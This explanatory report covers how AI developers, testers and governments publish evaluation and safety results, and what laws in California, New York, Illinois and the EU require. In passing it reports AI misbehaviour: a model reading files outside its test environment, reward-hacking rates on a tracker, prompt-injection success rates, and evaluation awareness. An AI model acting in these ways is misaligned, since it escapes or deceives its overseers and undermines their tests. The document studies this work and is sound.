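# Public reporting of AI evaluation and safety metrics

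## What is reported, by whom and in which documents

Companies that build large AI models publish figures on what the models can do and how safely they behave, as do outside testing firms, universities and government institutes. These figures include scores on coding or biology tests, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and counts of incidents after release. The companies accompany the figures with arguments, often very long, about how dangerous a model is and what precautions it needs. Readers outside the company usually see the finished document but little of the evidence behind it.

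### Model, system and harness

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a system, which also includes tools, written instructions, filters and settings. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. Testers need a harness to run either one. This is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory during the test.

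Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the difference between a model and a system matters. The two have identical weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra filters that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos relaxes some of these filters for vetted customers. A biology score for Mythos is therefore closer to what the network can do, and a score for Fable is closer to what a member of the public can get out of it. The scores would be hard to interpret if Anthropic didn't note which of the two it used for each test.

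The harness matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out many steps with tools on its own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Such a test can miss what the same model does with a command line and several hours to work. The harness can also differ from the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, the company tested the model as an agent in Claude Code, its programming tool, but without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In that test, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Because the product has those safeguards, the figure probably understates how often it blocks such requests.

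### The forms of disclosure

Eight kinds of document carry most of the reporting.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | With the model | Anyone who can run the same version |
| System card | The developer | On release, with later addenda | Customers for visible behaviour; testers with special access for some of the rest |
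| Safety framework | The developer | Before the releases it governs, with revisions | Anyone can compare versions; insiders see how the company applies it |
| Risk report | The developer | Periodically | Reviewers who see the unredacted text |
| Results page | The developer | Continuously, in principle | Testers who have the same questions and grader |
| Government report | A public institute | After a round of testing | Other testers, if the institute names the models and methods |
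| Tracker or leaderboard | An outside firm or university | Continuously | Anyone, where the data and methods are open |
| Incident report | The developer, the injured party or an investigator | After the event | Whoever holds the logs |

The model card is the oldest of the developers' reporting formats. Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed it in 2019 as a structured description to accompany a trained model. According to tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the proposal asked for the model's version and type, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the evaluation data and metrics, and the known limitations. Developers adopted the format but often left parts of it incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that authors completed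 least often.

A system card, at least in principle, covers the whole product. This can require a separate document when a product has several parts. OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, for example, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose among them. Even there, as tairc points out, OpenAI's main evaluations covered particular models within the product. Developers also use the term loosely. Anthropic's system cards are mostly about one model, its tests and the decision to release it, and other developers publish similar material as a model card. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos card covers seven areas, from catastrophic risk and cyberattack to the model's own possible welfare, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

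In a safety framework, a developer names capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it will add safeguards or change its decisions. The framework does not contain results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for legal duties in California and the European Union. Readers can judge a test result against the thresholds, but the company that publishes them can also change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Comparing "below the threshold" in documents from different years therefore requires comparing the thresholds first.

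That risk report differs from a system card in that Anthropic uses it to argue, in numbered claims, how much danger its models pose, including models it has not released. The part on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, rests on four sub-claims, one of them about experience with earlier Anthropic models. The great merit of this format is that readers can challenge any step of the argument. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than it believes. The public version has redactions, however, and the argument is difficult to audit where premises are missing.

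System cards and risk reports also update each other. In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The summary doesn't give a probability for either rating.

Both documents describe a model at a fixed date. OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to report results on an ongoing basis, after what Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* described as claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. On the page, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), readers could compare the company's models on four kinds of text test:

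- Disallowed content: an automatic grader checked whether the model produced forbidden material and, separately, whether it complied with harmless requests.
- Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One score, goodness@0.1, gives the model's safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.
- Hallucinations, or factual errors, on two sets of questions, with web browsing switched off.
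- Instruction hierarchy: whether the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction when two conflicted.

OpenAI called this a subset of its tests and promised periodic updates. It is unclear how long the updates lasted. A copy of the hub outside OpenAI's site gives 14 May 2025 as the last update, though the live page may have changed since. OpenAI clearly still maintains its *Deployment safety* page, a running list of system cards and addenda that includes an update of 29 October 2026. Following one measure across models is harder there because the scores are in separate documents. There may be a reasonable explanation for letting old comparisons lapse. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard disallowed-content test, which therefore no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. Testers call such a test saturated, and its scores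 stay flat whether or not the models improve.

Government reports vary considerably in what readers can learn from them. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that runs public benchmarks, criticised the UK AI Safety Institute for publishing results for five language models without naming them. A buyer could learn from those results that some models had a weakness, but not whether theirs was one of them. The US standards institute NIST has published reports of another kind. In June 2025 it published a pilot study on generating text and detecting machine-written text, and in November 2025 one in which human testers used AI applications in set scenarios.

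Independent trackers run the same tests on every developer's models. This addresses a problem that Stanford CRFM described in the same work. Developers chose their own safety benchmarks, generally a narrow set, so their results could not be compared directly. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks cover subjects including prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

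Results vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which follows reporting by TechCrunch, gives reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A company's name is therefore not a reliable indication of how its models rank. Exact versions and dates matter too. Gray Swan's announcement gives 0.7% as the lowest reward-hacking rate and does not name GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models, which suggests the two accounts draw on different versions of the results.

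Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The company says, however, that it funds the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and releases the results for others to examine. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which somewhat supports the claim of editorial control. Open results are better evidence than the company's assurances because sceptics can examine them.

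Incident reports describe events that nobody planned as tests. They may be published separately or as part of another document. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the Fable and Mythos card that Mythos 5.1 had read files outside its closed test environment.

### Results, claims and decisions

Any of these documents may mix results, claims and decisions. A result is what testers measured, such as 41 correct answers out of 50 under stated conditions. A claim is a conclusion drawn from results, such as that a model cannot do an expert virologist's job. A decision is what the developer then does, such as releasing the model, restricting it or adding a filter. Readers tend to check the results and accept the claims and decisions along with them. tairc notes that a result such as 82 percent accuracy is incomplete without the dataset version, prompt format, scoring method, system configuration and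 other details.

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card has a short passage on chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons.

The summary states the result without numbers. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. This wording leaves open whether it improved on others. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities because the remaining weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for scarce expertise. It decided to release the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as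 Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's statement that it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities is partly a claim and partly a decision, since a company can do this as a precaution without having proved that the model has them.

The claim rests on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so any error in the judgement on that model could carry over. Anthropic had said three weeks earlier that it was somewhat uncertain of that judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, examined the same kind of argument for the previous Opus model. He thought it reasonable to say that a model no more capable than one below the threshold is also below it, as long as a lower price and higher speed do not change the answer. That condition deserves more attention than it gets, because someone who can make more attempts may get further with an equally capable model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs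 and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is cheaper and faster than Opus 5.

The decision is the easiest part of this for an outsider to verify. Customers can see that the safeguards exist, and biologists whose legitimate work triggers them can apply to Anthropic for wider access. Specialist testers can try to break the filters, but confirming that they are the same filters used on Fable 5.1 would take inside knowledge.

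The result is much harder to check. The filters that protect the public also stop most outsiders from repeating the biology tests, and a vetted laboratory would still need the test materials and access to Mythos 5.1 for the comparison. An expert in biosecurity can assess the claim that the weaknesses would hold back a weapons programme, but only from Anthropic's description of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two evaluators, one of which is METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. METR's review did not check the biology result or the claim. It looked at whether the model would speed up AI research and did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold (METR, 2026).

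### Why page count misleads

Of the three developers compared here, Anthropic publishes the most by volume. The table of contents of its Fable and Mythos card runs to page 210. OpenAI released a shorter document for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full suite of safety evaluations, deliberate attacks on the model by cybersecurity and biology testers, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card stingy compared with Anthropic's. Google published even less for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, it gave a brief overview that mentioned several tests but not their results. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these examples show each company's practice at the time and are not a current ranking.

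The same critic found that Anthropic's document on Opus 4.5, though 150 pages long, also described tests and withheld their results. Much of the length of such documents goes to other subjects. In the Fable and Mythos card, general capabilities take up about 40 pages and model welfare 27, while the evaluations for chemical and biological weapons fill 16. The capability pages are useful to customers and somewhat useful for judging risk, but doubling them would not make the weapons claim any easier to check.

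How developers divide material between documents also distorts page counts. OpenAI covers GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so the addendum may be short because it relies on the longer card. A fairer test is to pick the claim on which a release depends and check whether the developer reports the result behind it, including which version was tested, in what harness, how many times, and with what failures. A ten-page card could do better on this test than a two-hundred-page one.

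## What laws and pledges require to be published

For years, AI developers in the United States could choose whether to publish a system card. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some of this reporting, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws mainly cover frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. They differ in how much of the reporting must be public rather than sent only to officials.

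| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Public, at release | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, but machine-readable | A summary, under certain conditions |
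| Public, at other times | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework; redacted audit report every year | Framework summary, under the same conditions |
| Authority only | Summaries of risk from internal use | As in California | As in California | Full model report and unredacted framework |
| Incident reports to the authority | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
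| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's report at release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer must publish a report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. A smaller company need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact it. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish all of this in a system card rather than a separate document.

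The word "summarise" is broad enough that a developer doesn't have to give the number of attempts, the harness, the tested version or a confidence interval. Anthropic's short passage on biological weapons for Opus 5.5 contains no scores, but it would probably satisfy the law on that risk even without the rest of the card. Lawmakers encouraged but did not require developers to follow the industry's best practices in these reports.

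The law also has a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
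- evade the control of its developer or user.

The duty to report therefore does not cover hallucination rates or most of the other scores on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub. It also does not cover small harms that add up to a large total, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Each developer chooses its own thresholds but must then comply with what it wrote. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can therefore find out when and why a threshold changed, though the company remains free to change it. Unfortunately, developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks because they are easier to comply with than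 precise ones.

A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more than the report does. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could also apply to a blog post or an interview. However, it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a risk assessment was unreasonable without seeing the tests.

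### What California lets developers withhold

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve the redaction first. The developer can shorten the description if a fuller one would reveal what it is protecting, so readers may learn little more than that something is missing.

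California doesn't require a company to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when others get access. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The risk report in which Anthropic discusses unreleased models therefore goes beyond what the state requires it to publish.

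Developers must also report incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The full text of the law, in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them with an ordinary records request. From 1 January 2027 the office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but in anonymised and aggregated form.

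Few events will count as critical safety incidents. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Without physical harm or a realised catastrophe, an episode such as Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its test environment counts only if the model used deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

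Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, roughly the smallest that the penalty clause covers. The clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to publish the basic report but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't, according to AGORA's copy. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine for most companies.

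### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats much of the text of California's law. The legislature first passed a different version, then replaced it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the replacement as more in line with California's law. The final version became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Senate Bill S08828* (LegiPlex, 2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

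Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and disclose their owners and contacts. The office publishes a list of registered developers, which helps outsiders because they can't easily tell which companies a law based on computing power covers.

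The office can also make rules, and the act allows it to consider further requirements to report or publish information. This could become the most important difference from California. If summaries of test results are uninformative, New York's office might be able to ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. It doesn't have to do so, and developers can still redact information to protect trade secrets and security.

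Illinois requires an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the main step beyond the other two states. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a draft of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. Illinois's requirement will start two years earlier than the one in that draft would have.

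From 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety experts. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings.
2. The auditor gets whatever materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that it read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
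3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, how well its internal controls work, and what methods the audit used.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

The audit assesses compliance rather than danger. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the assessments it described and followed its own framework, without having to decide whether a biology test was any good or whether a threshold was in the right place. The auditor could also check whether the redacted passages support the published claims, which outsiders usually can't do, but might decline because the act requires an opinion only on compliance.

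The developer chooses and pays the auditor and makes the redactions. If state officials ask for the report, the act entitles them to a copy "with redactions", so they may know little more than the public does about a passage the company removed.

Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments at release. Researchers could collect these automatically, but the act does not require developers to measure the same things, so the summaries may not be comparable across developers.

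The start date for these summaries is not entirely clear. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says most of the act's provisions take effect in 2027 and those on frameworks and audits in 2028. The release report is in the same section as the framework but has no separate start date, so it seems to be due a year before the framework it is based on. This probably won't matter much, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

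As in California, the attorney general enforces the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits, and its act states that private parties have no right to sue over violations. Someone who notices a missing report can tell the attorney general or the press but can't enforce the duty themselves.

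### Europe's report to the regulator

The European Union gives officials much more information than the states do but guarantees the public less. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but developers that don't follow it must show compliance by other means.

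Under the safety commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has already reached, and state the assumptions behind that estimate. None of the three states requires such a forecast. The company must include a changelog with each update and assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

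The model report is the nearest European equivalent to a system card. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company must give the AI Office this report, detailing how it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, before placing a model on the market. The public has no general right to the report. The code provides for a published summary of the framework and model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may remove sensitive material from the summary.

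This arrangement lets a company tell a regulator things about weapons or security that it couldn't safely publish. But the public has to trust the AI Office to read the report critically, and can't check whether it did. The Commission gained its powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. The fines in Article 101 of the Act are far larger than those in the American states.

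A company that releases a model in both California and the EU may have to publish a summary for California and send a full report to the EU's AI Office. If the summary were more reassuring than the report, the AI Office would be well placed to notice, but the code's confidentiality rules could make it difficult for the office to tell anyone else.

### The 2023 pledge and the lapses of 2025

Before these laws, the main American promise was a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. They promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published in 2025, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that year weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same year without a system card.

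Whether Google broke its word is debatable, because the pledge has no deadline and some people argued that a report could come out after the model. Transformer accepted that Google might not have technically broken the commitment but still found its conduct concerning, since for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This seems right to the extent that a safety report is meant to inform people deciding whether to use a model. The GPT-4.1 case depends on whether the release was "significant", since the pledge applies to "significant" releases and companies could disagree in good faith about which those are.

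California's law requires a developer to publish the report no later than it releases the model. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company might avoid the deadline by describing an early public release as a test. A model like GPT-4.1 would need a report only if it counted as a frontier model or a substantially modified one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model qualifies, because they don't know how much computing power the company used. The legislature evidently saw this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or company meets the definitions when it recommends changes to them.

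Publishing the reports on time would not have answered every question, because a deadline does not guarantee the quality of the evidence. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biological-risk tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell.

### The unpublished federal framework

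The federal government also tests frontier models, and it publishes even less about this than the companies do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finalised a framework for the tests by the beginning of August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the framework or said when it would. Participation is voluntary, and neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a test took place. The public knew of one case because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model.

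The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, sent the White House a formal written request to release the secret framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The White House did not respond to CBS News's repeated requests for comment.

A Semafor columnist argued for secrecy but conceded much of the case against it. He thought the practical use of the tests was to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could be valuable for cyberattack and cyberdefence and which a government would want to keep private. He also suspected there was not much of a method to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is young. But he pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, and that secrecy does not inspire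 confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

The security argument is good for only some of this information. If testers find that a model can break into a certain kind of network, publishing the details could help attackers before anyone fixes the weakness. This hardly applies to the names of the models tested or to a general account of the standards. Developers already discuss the framework with the government, so secrecy is unlikely to stop them from training their models to pass the standards, and mostly keeps the framework from everyone else. If the method is still immature, outside experts could help improve it.

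## Counts of what developers disclose

Laws and pledges set out what developers should publish, and several research groups have read developers' documents and counted what they disclose. The best-known count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general model that people adapt for many products.

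### How the index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into building a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the developer forbids and whether the developer discloses incidents.

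The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model as of May 2025, answering every indicator, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the team wrote the report itself from public documents. Two team members then scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points. The final score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into dealing with the index.

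The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The best-known developers were in between, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures produce the stated average.)

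### How much of the fall is real

Most of the 17-point drop in one year comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by five or six points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall mean by more than eight points. The remaining three or so points come from the absence of five companies that had scored above the average of the other nine in 2024.

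Even the drop of five or six points depends heavily on one company, the French developer Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship had changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. The other eight companies' scores fell by only one or two points on average. Gains at IBM (31 points) and Writer (16) slightly outweighed losses at Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), and the remaining four each fell by less than ten.

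The indicators changed as well. The team kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it trained for. Without scores for the 2025 documents on the 2024 indicators, there's no way to tell how much of a lower score comes from a harder test and how much from worse disclosure.

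Some of the decline is clearly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power, and Meta stopped giving the number of chips it used. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Disclosure probably got worse at several large developers, but the headline figures greatly exaggerate how much.

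### What the index finds on evaluation and risk

A company's total score is a poor guide to its safety reporting, because disclosing the water used in training earns as many points as publishing a risk evaluation. OpenAI's total was about half of AI21 Labs', but both got three of the five points on risk. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI got no points on risk.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This is a serious omission because a model may do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones.

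Companies published much less on risk. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results on release. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked, and no company published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue its maker. This is plausible, but developers can also have a commercial reason to publish risk results. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and may want to see the tests first, which could be part of the reason IBM publishes so much.

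The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, also found major gaps in how xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed their risk assessments. It put these companies well behind the top three. Both indexes describe 2025, before California's reporting law took effect, so American companies may do better in later editions.

### Safety results for Chinese models

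The Transparency Index covered only two Chinese developers, with one model each. In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 857, or 1.1%, had a result published at or before launch.

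SemiAnalysis used a fairly strict definition of safety disclosure. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding about a named model's harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general statements that the company had trained or tested the model for safety. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Another 13 neither met the definition nor were counted as having no disclosure. In those cases, the company may have made only a general statement.

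The researchers also didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. This is reasonable because a smaller version can behave differently, but it greatly affects the percentage. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest gets credit for one release in eight, while a company that releases only the largest and publishes the same tests scores 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their versions differently. The count included 116 research models and 741 product models.

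For the same reason, 3.6% is not evidence that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release small versions and updates, and their percentage under the same rules is unknown.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattack, biology and loss of control. That finding doesn't depend on how many small versions a company releases, and it concerns the models for which such tests matter most. SemiAnalysis noted that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

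### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) counted what information accompanies individual scores. They built a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers and checks each record for missing information. The abstract gives 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but the body gives a total of 101,955 results.

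The tool first works out exactly what each score refers to. For example, someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The tool traces this to accuracy on a particular set called MATH-500, as used by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It then computes four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the record have the basic settings for running the test again? These are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, the tool also looks for the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.
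- Completeness: how many of 28 fields are filled in for a benchmark, including its purpose, scoring and known limitations? The median was 10.7%, or three fields out of 28.
- Provenance: did the developer or someone else report the score? Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. The tool also shows any known risks of relying on that benchmark.
- Comparability: where there are several reports, do the settings differ, or do the scores differ by more than 5%? Among 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported the same metric, 51.9% exceeded that threshold.

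Developers disclosed fewer of the basic test settings than independent testers did. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results, the developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of these settings and the independent testers' records contained 16.6%. A company that ran its own test must have known the settings, so it omitted them either by oversight or by choice.

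Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear, because the tool reads only what its software collects, much of it from leaderboards, and might miss a setting reported in the appendix of a long system card. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. This is true, but a platform that used more sources might show fewer gaps.

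The 10.7% completeness figure may depend as much on how many benchmarks had automatically generated descriptions as on what the benchmarks' creators wrote down. Many of the 28 fields come from those descriptions, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark probably did not.

The disagreement between testers also needs careful interpretation, because the 5% threshold ignores chance, and two honest runs of a short test could exceed it. Only 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party exceeded it, so the problem looks much smaller or larger depending on how the results are grouped. The finding that almost every score comes from a single party seems more solid and more worrying, because nobody can notice a disagreement when there is only one report.

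### Missing reports and missing tests

These counts measure what an outsider can find, which matters because a hospital or a bank choosing a model can't rely on tests it has never seen. A company with no published result may still have run a test. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. This statement could well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it, and it wouldn't count as a result under SemiAnalysis's rules.

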